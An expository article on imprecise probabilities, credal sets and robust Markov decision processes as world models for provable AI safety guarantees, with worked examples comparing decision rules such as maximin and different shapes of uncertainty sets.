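# Imprecise probabilities and credal sets as world models for safety guarantees

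## Sets of probability distributions and the guarantees they give

Imprecise probability is the study of uncertainty using bounds on probabilities, or sets of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. It bears on AI safety because of one proposal for making AI systems trustworthy. Engineers would specify which effects of a system are acceptable, write a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world outside it, and prove that the effects stay acceptable in the model. Whether the proof carries over to the world depends on the model's probabilities, and nobody knows those precisely for most of the events that matter.

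A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. If nobody has tossed or examined a coin, a modeller might assign heads a probability of 0.5 because nothing favours heads over tails. If someone then tosses it a hundred times and about half the tosses land heads, the modeller still assigns 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes the same point by comparing a fair coin with one of unknown bias. The model satisfies a safety claim that heads has probability at least 0.3 both before and after the tosses, although before them the coin could have had two tails for all anyone knew.

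A set of distributions distinguishes the two situations. Before the tosses, the set contains every probability of heads from 0 to 1, and the claim fails because some members of the set put heads below 0.3. After the tosses, a narrow range around 0.5 is defensible, and the claim passes. A model with a single probability also captures the difference, in how far the next few tosses would move the estimate, but a check against the current estimate alone ignores it. Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty* when nobody assigns a single distribution to what is uncertain, as with the untossed coin.

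### Credal sets and their bounds

A distribution $p$ over a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome $x$ a probability $p(x) \ge 0$, and these add up to 1. A *credal set* $\mathcal{M}$ is a non-empty, closed, convex set of such distributions that represents a state of belief. Convex means that if $p$ and $q$ are in the set, so is every mixture $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Closed means that the set includes its boundary. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) notes that credal sets are usually, but not always, closed and convex.

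Now let $f$ be any quantity that depends on the outcome, such as a cost or a reward. Each member of the set gives $f$ an expected value. The *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* are the smallest and largest of these, in the notation of Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_x p(x) f(x), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_x p(x) f(x).$$

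For an event $A$, let $f$ be 1 when $A$ happens and 0 when it does not. The formulas for lower and upper expectation then give the *lower probability* $\underline{P}(A)$ and the *upper probability* $\overline{P}(A)$. The lower values determine the upper ones, because $\overline{E}(f) = -\underline{E}(-f)$ and $\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$. Much of the older literature calls expectation "prevision".

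If a component fails with a probability $\theta$ between 0.01 and 0.05, and a failure costs 100 while normal operation costs nothing, the expected cost is $100\theta$. The lower expectation of the cost is 1 and the upper expectation is 5. These bounds are enough to prove that the expected cost is below 6, but not that it is below 4. The midpoint estimate of 0.03 would give an expected cost of 3, which would appear to meet the limit of 4. For a cost, the upper expectation is the worst case. Most of the planning literature uses rewards instead, so a failure has a reward of −100 and the worst case is the lower expectation, −5.

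The lower probability of failure is 0.01 and the lower probability of normal operation is 0.95, which add up to 0.96. Under a single distribution the two would add up to 1. The missing 0.04 is the width of the interval, and it can be read as how much the evidence leaves undetermined about the component. A credal set puts no weights on its members. Adding weights, say half on 0.01 and half on 0.05, would close the gap but bring back the single distribution, with a failure probability of 0.03 and an expected cost of 3.

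An *extreme point* of a credal set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. The component's set has two, the distributions with $\theta = 0.01$ and $\theta = 0.05$. A credal set for a variable with two possible values never has more than two extreme points, so *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues, 2020) points out that a single interval is the most general credal set for such a variable. With three outcomes, a credal set can have more extreme points. If the component can also run in a degraded state, with probability between 0.05 and 0.10 and at a cost of 20, and the failure interval stays the same, the set becomes a rectangle. Its four corners have expected costs of 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the bounds on the expected cost are 2 and 7.

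Checking the corners was enough because an expected value is linear in the probabilities. Every distribution in the set is a mixture of the corners, or extreme points, and its expected value is the same mixture of their expected values. This weighted average cannot be lower than the expected value at the worst corner. Each further outcome with its own interval can double the number of corners, but there is no need to list them when linear constraints define the set. Finding the lower expectation is then a linear programme, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

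The same averaging argument covers sets that are not convex. Suppose an engineer has only two candidate distributions, $p$ and $q$, from two rival studies. Their *convex hull* adds every mixture of the two. Each mixture has an expected value between those of $p$ and $q$, so assuming convexity does not change the lower and upper expectations. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended convexity on other grounds, arguing that someone torn between two distributions should keep every weighted average of them open as a possible resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* finds those grounds not very clearly spelled out.

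Taking the convex hull can still lose independence, even if it holds under every distribution in the original set. Suppose two components fail independently, each with probability 1/3 if they come from a good batch and 2/3 if they come from a bad one. An even mixture of the two cases gives each component a failure probability of 1/2, but the probability that both fail is 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence would require. The hull therefore contains distributions under which the failures are correlated. It gives the same bounds on any expected value as the original set, but a proof that relies on independence under every distribution in the set no longer holds.

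*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* shows that each lower expectation comes from exactly one closed convex credal set. This set contains every distribution whose expected value for each quantity $f$ is at least the lower bound for $f$. One can therefore work with either the set or its bounds, whichever is easier.

### What a guarantee asserts

Write $p^*$ for the true distribution. Every guarantee that rests on a credal set has the form

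$$\text{if } p^* \in \mathcal{M}, \quad \text{then} \quad \underline{E}(f) \le E_{p^*}[f] \le \overline{E}(f).$$

The proof takes one line. If the true distribution is in the set, it is one of the distributions over which the minimum and maximum are taken. The proof requires no assumption about which member is true or which members are more likely.

If the true distribution is outside the set, the theorem doesn't guarantee the bounds, though some may still hold. For example, a component with a failure probability of 0.005 lies outside the interval from 0.01 to 0.05, but its expected cost of 0.5 is still below the ceiling of 5. With a failure probability of 0.08, the expected cost is 8, which exceeds the ceiling. By the correspondence above, a distribution outside a closed convex set always violates the bound for at least one quantity, which may or may not be relevant to safety.

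"Worst case" here means the worst distribution, not the worst outcome. The bound of 5 limits the average cost, so the component can still fail tomorrow and cost 100. A claim that failure will practically never happen concerns the upper probability of failure, which is 0.05 in the example.

To offer such a guarantee, one must justify the set and compute the bound. The set of all distributions is trivial to justify because it always contains the true one. For the component, however, that set allows any failure probability from 0 to 1, so the bounds on the expected cost are 0 and 100, which adds no information. Each narrowing of the set makes the bound more useful but requires evidence that the set still contains the true distribution.

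The evidence can run out in places that are easy to overlook. Suppose a designer installs two copies of a component so that the system fails only if both do, and suppose each copy fails with probability exactly 0.05. If the copies fail independently, both fail with probability 0.0025. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the general inequality

$$\max\{0,\; p(A) + p(B) - 1\} \;\le\; p(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\{p(A),\; p(B)\}$$

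allows anything from 0 to 0.05. The upper end is twenty times the independent figure, and a shared power supply could bring the truth close to it. A designer who assumes independence has narrowed the set a great deal, and test data on each copy separately cannot support that step.

The justification for a set can also stop holding after deployment, because a set that contained the true distribution during testing may not contain it in fog. An article from the University of York on world models for autonomous systems argues that a deployed system must keep checking whether its assumptions still hold, for instance when visibility deteriorates or road conditions move beyond the expected limits.

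Computing the bound is a separate problem. A single component needs only arithmetic, but a system that runs for fifty steps, with two extreme points to consider at each step, has $2^{50}$ sequences of extreme points, about a thousand trillion. Some models have algorithms that avoid enumerating these sequences, while for others the problem is provably hard. If the exact set is difficult to work with, one can replace it with a simpler set that contains it. The minimum over the larger set cannot be higher, so the resulting bound is still valid, though it may be looser. If the set leaves out the true distribution, however, the only remedy is to notice the omission and widen the set.

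### Models in which a system acts

A system that acts repeatedly needs a world model that includes actions. The standard choice is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basics. An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Each state $s$ and action $a$ has a reward $R(s,a)$ and a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to each next state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that selects actions, possibly at random, based on the state or the history. For many objectives, a policy that fixes a single action for each state is optimal.

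Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest expected total reward that any policy can collect from state $s$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. *Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with a guess for the value of every state, usually zero. It puts the guesses into the right-hand side, takes the results as new guesses, and repeats until they stop changing. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

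In the component example, suppose an operator chooses each day between full load and half load. Full load earns 10 and leads to a failure with probability 0.03. Half load earns 7 and never leads to a failure. After a failure, the operator spends the next day replacing the component, at a reward of −100, and then starts again. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a first guess of zero, successive estimates of the working state's value are 10, 16.03 and 21.54, and they converge to about 71.1. Full load is optimal by a small margin, since always running at half load is worth 70.

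If the failure probability at full load is 0.05, permanent full load is worth only 52.6, compared with about 90 at 0.01, and half load is the better policy by a wide margin. The credal set from the beginning, an interval from 0.01 to 0.05, is therefore wide enough to reverse the decision. An operator who had entered only the midpoint into the MDP would not have learned this from the solution.

Suilen and colleagues call the assumption of precisely known transition probabilities "often prohibitive in practice". In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the probabilities are estimated from data and so have statistical error. In formal verification, where engineers prove properties of a system mathematically, the full model is often too large to build, and sampling from it introduces the same kind of error. A *robust MDP* replaces the single transition function with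 a set of them, and an imagined opponent called *nature* picks the worst one in the set. In an *interval MDP*, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, as the failure probability does here. Value iteration still works for many such models, with each update finding the minimum value over nature's choices for each action, then taking the action with the highest minimum.

### Origins

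The distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who called the first "risk" and the second "uncertainty" in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets on an urn of partly unknown composition for which many people's choices fit no single distribution. Levi developed credal sets from the 1970s on. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which conditions on a person's preferences are equivalent to ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of distributions. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its most complete theory and much of its vocabulary. Computer scientists came to similar models through interval Markov chains and MDPs with bounded parameters. For robust MDPs, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform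 Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where no available hypothesis describes the environment exactly, dates from 2020.

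## Deciding whether to use a set, and how to choose an action from it

The operator in the last example runs at full load if the failure probability is 0.03 and at half load if it is 0.05. A Bayesian, who always represents beliefs with a single distribution, would pick one probability or an average and act on it. Someone with a credal set keeps the whole interval and needs another way to choose an action. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have debated which approach is right since the 1950s, mostly through arguments about bets.

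### Ellsberg's urn and the axioms for maximin

An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of drawing each colour, the first preference requires $r > b$ and the second requires $b + y > r + y$, which means $b > r$, so no single distribution fits both preferences.

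A set of probability distributions accounts for both preferences. Let $r$, the probability of red, be 1/3, and let $b$, the probability of blue, be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lower probability of winning is then 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Anyone who ranks the bets by lower probability therefore prefers red to blue, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow".

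In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) held that such choices are deliberate, and that many reasonable people do not wish to obey the axioms of rational choice that they violate. Leonard Savage, who wrote those axioms, violated them himself when Ellsberg tried the bets on him. Ellsberg did not claim that people look only at the worst case, but that they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a rival explanation, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people suspect whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. A model with precise probabilities can capture that suspicion. In some experiments, the pattern was less common than its fame suggests. The urn example shows that such preferences are orderly, but it does not show that anyone ought to have them.

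The axioms behind this ranking come from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. An *act* assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Four of their six axioms are standard: preferences rank all acts consistently, they are continuous, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the person is not indifferent between all acts. The other two axioms depart from the usual theory:

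- Certainty independence: $f$ is better than $g$ exactly when $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)h$ is better than $\alpha g + (1-\alpha)h$, for every *constant* act $h$ and every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. The usual theory demands this for every act $h$.
- Uncertainty aversion: if $f$ and $g$ are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

An example shows why $h$ is restricted. An urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If a fair coin decides which colour they bet on, the bet wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. The usual axiom implies that this hedge is worth no more than a plain bet on red, while the weaker axiom allows it to be worth more.

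Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy all the axioms except the one against total indifference if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a non-empty, closed, convex set $C$ of distributions such that

$$f \succeq g \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(g)].$$

The remaining axiom makes $C$ unique. The theorem's decision rule is the *maximin rule*, which chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. However, the set in the theorem comes from the person's preferences, so a nervous person could have a very wide set despite excellent data. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention a second reading, in which $C$ contains the distributions that a statistical problem leaves possible. A safety guarantee needs that reading, and the evidence for the set must then come from outside the theorem.

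### Priors that the evidence does not supply

A different argument for sets starts from the prior, the distribution a Bayesian holds before seeing data. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 and nothing more is known. Three priors all treat the possibilities "equally" but disagree on how likely a side of at most 1/2 is. Spreading probability evenly over side lengths gives 1/2, over the area of a face gives 1/4, and over volume gives 1/8. A ticket that costs 0.3 and pays 1 if the side is at most 1/2 is therefore a good buy on the first prior and a bad one on the other two.

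In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) considers six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet is best if that probability is below 0.4, another if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and a third if it is above 2/3, so choosing a single probability from this range in effect chooses the bet.

*Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the endpoints of an interval are also a modelling choice, but argues that they are less arbitrary than a single number. A modeller who doubts the endpoints can also widen the interval, but this loosens the bound.

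### The coin and the die

In 2026 David Dalrymple, who works on world models for AI safety, posed a puzzle meant as an argument against using any single probability distribution. A gambler knows that a coin is more than 5% unfair, so heads has a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55, but doesn't know the direction or exact size of the bias. The gambler may bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair 20-sided die showing 12 or more, which has probability 0.45.

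Under any single distribution, heads has some probability $p$ and tails has $1-p$. The larger of the two is at least 0.5, so one of the coin bets beats the die. Averaging over possible biases gives another single $p$, so the same result holds. Yet Dalrymple considers the die a rational choice, because whoever supplied the coin may have predicted the bet and rigged the coin against it. If the set allows every $p$ from 0 to 1, the lower probability of winning either coin bet is 0, and maximin picks the die.

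Commenters replied that a single distribution can also favour the die, provided it covers different ways the coin might behave, such as "the coin lands opposite to the bet". A gambler who is certain of this hypothesis expects both coin bets to lose and the die to win with probability 0.45. If the gambler instead gives the hypothesis probability $w$ and otherwise treats heads and tails alike, each coin bet wins with probability $(1-w)/2$, which is below 0.45 when $w$ exceeds 0.1.

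Dalrymple answered that this is a conditional distribution, which gives the coin's behaviour *given* a bet, and not a distribution over how the coin lands. On his account an orthodox Bayesian world model is one joint distribution over all variables. Any such distribution implies some overall probability of heads, and the die loses again. (His own, more general definition of belief admits conditional distributions.)

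For planning, the commenters have the stronger argument. The transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ of an MDP are already conditional on the action, so a single MDP can describe a coin that responds to the bet. The advantage of using a set is that nobody has to put a number on $w$. If the coin does not respond to the bet, the gambler can do better than the die by privately tossing a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, which wins with probability 0.5 whatever the bias. The die is the right choice only for a gambler who can't randomise, or who faces a predictor good enough to foresee the private toss.

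### The case for a single distribution

Bayesians commonly represent uncertainty about a probability with a *hierarchical prior*, which puts weights on the possible values of an unknown parameter. If it puts half the weight on each end of the component's interval from 0.01 to 0.05, one component still fails with probability 0.03, but the failures of two components from the same batch are correlated, as in the earlier example of good and bad batches. The hierarchical prior therefore represents a shared cause of failure that the single number 0.03 leaves out. It also determines how far each test result moves the estimate, so a planner can work out whether a test is worth running. Sets can do worse here, because a set that allows every probability of heads may stay that wide whatever the results of the tosses.

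The difficulty is choosing the weights. With weight $w$ on 0.05, the component's expected cost is $1 + 4w$. This is below a limit of 4 if $w$ is less than 0.75, but the evidence that produced the interval gives no information about $w$. Putting a prior over $w$ raises the same problem for that prior. Bayesians answer that a prior only has to describe what someone knows, including how little they know. That may well be right about one person's beliefs, but it doesn't much help a regulator whose beliefs differ.

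Other arguments criticize maximin itself. The essay *Knightian uncertainty* describes a game with two boxes, each with a drawer A and a drawer B. The player faces one of the boxes without knowing which. Drawer B pays \$2 or \$10, depending on the box. In the worse box, drawer A loses \$1,000 with probability 99%, but its rare win is large enough to give it the higher expected value. A player using maximin compares the drawers' expected values in the worse box and opens drawer A, which most people would call reckless. The example is sound, because maximin guards only against the worst distribution. The essay proposes putting caution into the utilities, so that a ruinous loss counts for more than its dollar amount, and a user of credal sets can do the same.

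The essay's second example is weaker. A tennis match is over, and someone's credence that Anabel won "should be" either 0 or 1, but they can't tell which. The essay argues that under maximin this person would refuse odds of a billion to one on a player of their choice, because each bet loses for certain under one member of the set. But the person can choose the player by flipping a fair coin. The bet then wins with probability 1/2 under both members, so they would accept it under maximin.

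Bets that arrive one at a time pose another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts a version of an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga about a coin of unknown bias. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Together they pay 5 for certain. Taken alone, each has a lower expectation of −10, so a person who applies maximin to one bet at a time refuses both and forgoes the 5. Elga concluded that no decision rule for sets could forbid this, but later acknowledged in an erratum that one can. A person who knows that both bets are coming can avoid the problem by comparing whole plans, because accepting both has a lower expectation of 5 and refusing both has 0. Planners should therefore apply maximin to policies rather than to isolated steps.

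### Five decision rules on two arms

An *arm* is an option with an unknown chance of success. Arm A succeeds with a probability in [0.3, 0.7] and arm B with a probability in [0.4, 0.8]. A success gives a reward of 1. Suppose first that the two probabilities can vary separately.

Maximin compares the arms' lower expectations, 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, and picks B. *Interval dominance* discards an action only if its upper expectation is below another action's lower expectation. A's upper expectation, 0.7, is above B's lower expectation, 0.4, so both arms survive. *Maximality* discards an action $a$ if some other action $b$ has a higher expected reward under every distribution in the set, that is, if $\underline{E}(f_b - f_a) > 0$, where $f_a$ is the reward of $a$. The lower expectation of B minus A is $0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$, so A survives, and B survives by the same test. *E-admissibility* keeps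 every action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. A is best when the expected rewards of A and B are (0.7, 0.4), and B is best when they are (0.3, 0.8), so it keeps both.

*Minimax regret* selects the action whose largest regret over the set is smallest. The regret of $a$ under $p$ is $\max_b E_p[f_b] - E_p[f_a]$, the amount by which $a$ falls short of the best available action. A can fall short by $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and B by $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$, so the rule selects B. If randomising is allowed, minimax regret selects pulling B with probability 5/8, which caps the regret at 0.1875, while maximin still selects pulling B every time.

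The rules also disagree in other cases. Suppose B is the same machine as A with an upgrade that always adds 0.1. The two intervals are the same as before, but B is now better than A under every distribution in the set. The table lists the options each rule keeps in both cases, and in the coin and die puzzle with every bias allowed, assuming the chooser cannot randomise.

| Rule | Arms vary separately | B is always A plus 0.1 | Coin and die |
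|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | B | B | die |
| Minimax regret | B | B | die |
| E-admissibility | A, B | B | heads, tails |
| Maximality | A, B | B | heads, tails, die |
| Interval dominance | A, B | A, B | heads, tails, die |

Interval dominance keeps A in the second case because it compares A's best value with B's worst, although the two never occur together. In the third case, maximality keeps the die because neither coin bet beats it under every bias. E-admissibility drops the die because under each bias one of the coin bets beats it. Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, that every maximal option survives interval dominance, and that E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two options. Under these three rules, evidence that shrinks the set can remove options from the list but never add any.

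Troffaes recommends interval dominance as a first filter because it takes little computation. For $n$ options it needs $2n$ lower and upper expectations, compared with $n^2 - n$ for maximality. Interval dominance does not work with dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind value iteration, so it is poorly suited to planning over many steps. Maximin has the practical advantage that the lower expectation it maximises is also the guarantee.

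### Does every action look catastrophic?

A set wide enough to be safe may contain a disaster for every action, but maximin can still rank the actions. Suppose a modeller gives 99% of the probability to a best estimate and lets the last 1% fall on any outcome. The lower expectation of an action is then 0.99 times its estimated value plus 0.01 times the value of its worst possible outcome. If a plan has an estimated value of 60, the default of doing nothing has 0, and the worst outcome for either is −1,000,000, their lower expectations are −9,940.6 and −10,000, so the plan is the maximin choice.

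Both lower expectations look catastrophic, but maximin still picks the plan because the same penalty of 10,000 applies to both actions. An absolute standard that required a lower expectation above −100 would reject both. Maximin's choice also depends on the penalty being the same for each action. If the modeller can imagine nothing worse than −100 for the default, the default's lower expectation rises to −1, and a plan would need an estimated value of about 10,100 to beat it. If the set contains every distribution, each action is worth exactly its worst outcome, so the plan and the default tie at −1,000,000 and the objection is correct.

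One reply is to narrow the set. Cutting the free 1% to 0.001% reduces the common penalty to 10, but only evidence about rare outcomes can justify the cut, and such evidence is usually the scarcest.

Another approach is to compare each plan with the default and bound the difference. Suppose an earthquake, with a probability of up to 0.01, causes a loss of 1,000,000 whether or not the plan goes ahead. This loss cancels in the comparison, leaving the plan better by 60 under every distribution. If the plan also adds its own risk of up to 0.0001 of the same loss, the difference ranges from −40 to 60. Maximality then keeps both options. Maximin selects the default, as does a rule that keeps the default unless the plan is better under every distribution. Minimax regret selects the plan, because the plan can fall short by at most 40 and the default by 60. None of these comparisons shows that either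 option is safe, because any danger common to both options cancels out.

Maximality can also cause paralysis, because it may permit nearly every action. *Should you go with your best guess?* discusses a case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Buying malaria nets affects population growth, which affects the far future in ways nobody can weigh, so under a wide credal set the nets may not rank above granting wishes to sick children. The essay attributes this problem to the breadth of the objective. For a narrow objective such as personal safety, no plausible distribution makes wandering blindly into the road safer than taking the pavement. This reply concedes that maximality may give little guidance for very broad objectives, but a specification that covers one machine for one hour is much more like the road case than the far-future case.

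### Which choices call for a set

A modeller can often check with little effort whether a set matters. In a one-off choice, if the same action is best at every extreme point, it is also best under every mixture of them, so any single distribution from the set would lead to the same decision. The set does matter in the operator's problem, because the best policy changes between 0.01 and 0.05. The safety claim needs its own check, because it can fail somewhere in the set even when the same action is best throughout.

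When mistakes do little harm and feedback is quick, a hierarchical prior usually works better. If A's true probability is 0.7 and B's is 0.4, someone who applies maximin to the original intervals on every pull never tries A and loses an average of 0.3 per round. A Bayesian who experiments would soon learn that A is better.

Plentiful data from stable conditions also favour a single distribution. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, puts cyber intrusions near this end of the spectrum, because they are common enough for statistics, and catastrophes caused by AI at the other end. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The probability of a star is 1/3 based on the visible faces alone, but it could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6 depending on the unseen ones. For existential catastrophe from AI, Lohn cites a study in which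 a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.001 and a concerned group 0.25. An interval between those figures would record the disagreement but, unlike the die's interval, would not be guaranteed to contain the true probability.

Sets are also the natural choice against a real adversary and when one party has to convince another. Even *Knightian uncertainty* favours playing defensively against a real adversary. When one party has to convince another, a proof under one prior convinces only those who accept that prior, while a bound over a set holds for every Bayesian whose distribution lies inside it, including one who rejects maximin as a decision rule. Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that most people already find arbitrarily precise beliefs unreasonable for many questions, so they are left to debate how imprecise to be in each case.

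## Choosing the shape of the set

A modeller who uses a set of distributions must specify which ones belong to it. Modellers usually pick a shape from a fairly short list, often some kind of ball around a best estimate, and then choose its size. The shape determines which evidence can justify the set, how hard it is to find the worst member, and which possibilities the modeller excludes without meaning to. Many of these shapes come from *distributionally robust optimisation*, the search for decisions that do best under the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the field in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

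The same example is used for every shape. A machine's job ends in failure, degraded operation or success, with values 0, 0.6 and 1. The best estimate $\hat p$ gives these outcomes probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the expected value is 0.78. The set sizes below are illustrative, because choosing a size from samples is a separate problem.

### Margins on the probabilities

*Probability intervals* bound the probability of each outcome separately. They suit evidence about individual outcomes, such as a supplier's stated range for the failure rate. With a margin of 0.1 on either side of each estimate, the worst case raises the probability of failure to 0.2 and lowers that of success to 0.5, giving a lower expectation of 0.68. Sorting the outcomes by value is enough to find this worst case.

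Definitions of interval MDPs often require each transition to have either a lower bound above zero or both bounds equal to zero, as Suilen and colleagues do. This fixes in advance which transitions can occur. It helps with goals such as "retry until the job succeeds", where a success probability of exactly 0 would mean that the machine never finishes. But a transition that the modeller left out is impossible in every model in the set.

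An *L1 ball* puts a single margin on the whole distribution:

$$\sum_x |p(x) - \hat p(x)| \le d.$$

An L1 ball limits the total error, however it is spread across outcomes. It suits repeated observations of one situation, where sampling theory can bound that error. Moving probability $m$ from one outcome to another makes a total change of $2m$, so a radius of 0.2 lets nature move 0.1 from success to failure, and the lower expectation is again 0.68. With three outcomes, one of the changes must balance the other two, so the ball and the intervals describe the same set. With four outcomes, the intervals would also let nature raise two probabilities by 0.1 and lower the other two by 0.1, a total change of 0.4, which the ball excludes. Sorting works for L1 balls too.

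A *contamination set* contains every mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat p + \varepsilon\, q,$$

where $q$ can be any distribution on the listed outcomes. The natural evidence is a model that is right under ordinary conditions, plus a reason to think that conditions are ordinary at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. The set in the last section that left 1% of the probability free was of this kind, and the worst case is just as easy to find here. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the lower expectation is $0.9 \times 0.78 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.702$.

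The contamination set does not allow for errors in the estimate for ordinary conditions. Every member gives success a probability of at least 0.54, so the set excludes the L1 ball's worst member, which gives success a probability of 0.5. The set also does not describe corrupted data, although the statistician Peter Huber developed the contamination model for that problem. If a tenth of the machine's test records are spurious failures, the true failure probability is 0, but every member of the contamination set puts it at 0.09 or more. The L1 ball of radius 0.2 covers this case as well. Kuhn and colleagues therefore connect corrupted data with the *total variation distance*, which is half the L1 distance and equals the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any event.

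All of these sets are special cases of sets defined by linear inequalities, which can also relate the probabilities of different outcomes. If engineers know that degraded operation is at least twice as likely as failure, adding that inequality to the L1 ball raises the lower expectation from 0.68 to 0.70. Pérez (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that, for such sets, the worst case of a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time, provided the distribution for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others and the policy assigns one action to each state.

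### Balls with other distances

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how quickly data drawn from $p$ would count against $\hat p$. A KL ball contains the distributions with

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)} \le r.$$

The worst member of the KL ball has probabilities proportional to $\hat p(x)\,e^{-\lambda f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the value of outcome $x$, so we can find it by searching over the single number $\lambda$. With $r = 0.05$, the worst probabilities are about 0.19, 0.34 and 0.47, and the lower expectation is 0.674. The ball suits problems where the possible outcomes are known and only their frequencies are uncertain. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) recommends KL in that case.

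The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping its arguments gives a different condition, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \le r$. The distributions $p$ that satisfy it form what Kuhn and colleagues call a *likelihood set*. If $\hat p$ records the observed frequencies, the set contains every distribution under which the likelihood of the data is at least some chosen value. Several theorems in their survey show that, with many samples, this set gives the least conservative confidence bound on an expected loss. With $r = 0.05$, the lower expectation in the example is 0.666.

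A *Wasserstein ball* takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. If $\hat p$ is pictured as piles of sand, one for each outcome, the Wasserstein distance from $\hat p$ to $p$ is the least work needed to rearrange the piles into $p$, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. The worst member of the ball can be found by solving a linear programme. Suppose degraded operation is one step from both failure and success, which are two steps from each other. With a radius of 0.1, the most damaging change is to move 0.1 of the probability from degraded operation to failure, which gives a lower expectation of 0.72. If the distance between two outcomes is instead their difference in value, the same radius gives 0.68.

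This shape fits errors that have a physical size, as when a simulator predicts a robot's position to within a few centimetres. It excludes distributions that give a large probability to outcomes far from those the estimate expects. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) show in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* that, for two outcomes a distance $D$ apart, the probability of a catastrophe can rise from its estimate $q$ to at most $q + \varepsilon/D$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius. A modeller who places the catastrophe ten units away and sets the radius at 0.1 has therefore assumed that its probability is at most 0.01 above the estimate. Because the distance scale helps set this limit, a reviewer should ask for evidence for it, as for any other probability claim.

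### Moments and lists

When the evidence consists of averages, we can use a *moment set*, which contains every distribution whose mean, variance or other expected value equals a stated value or lies in a stated range. If we know from logs only that the machine's mean value is 0.78, its failure probability can be anything from 0 to 0.22. The upper bound comes from applying Markov's inequality to the shortfall from 1. Adding the exact variance would leave a single distribution, because the mean and variance together determine the probabilities of three outcomes. With more outcomes, very different distributions can share a mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues note that moment sets therefore retain some distributions that ample data would exclude.

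The worst case over a finite list of outcomes is again a linear programme. For continuous quantities, the problem is often tractable with constraints on means and variances, but constraints on higher moments generally make it NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

Moment sets can also rule out too much. Suppose records that contain no catastrophe yield a variance of at most 100. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a loss a million units beyond the mean is then at most one in ten billion. Few engineers would endorse that claim directly, but the modest-looking variance bound implies it.

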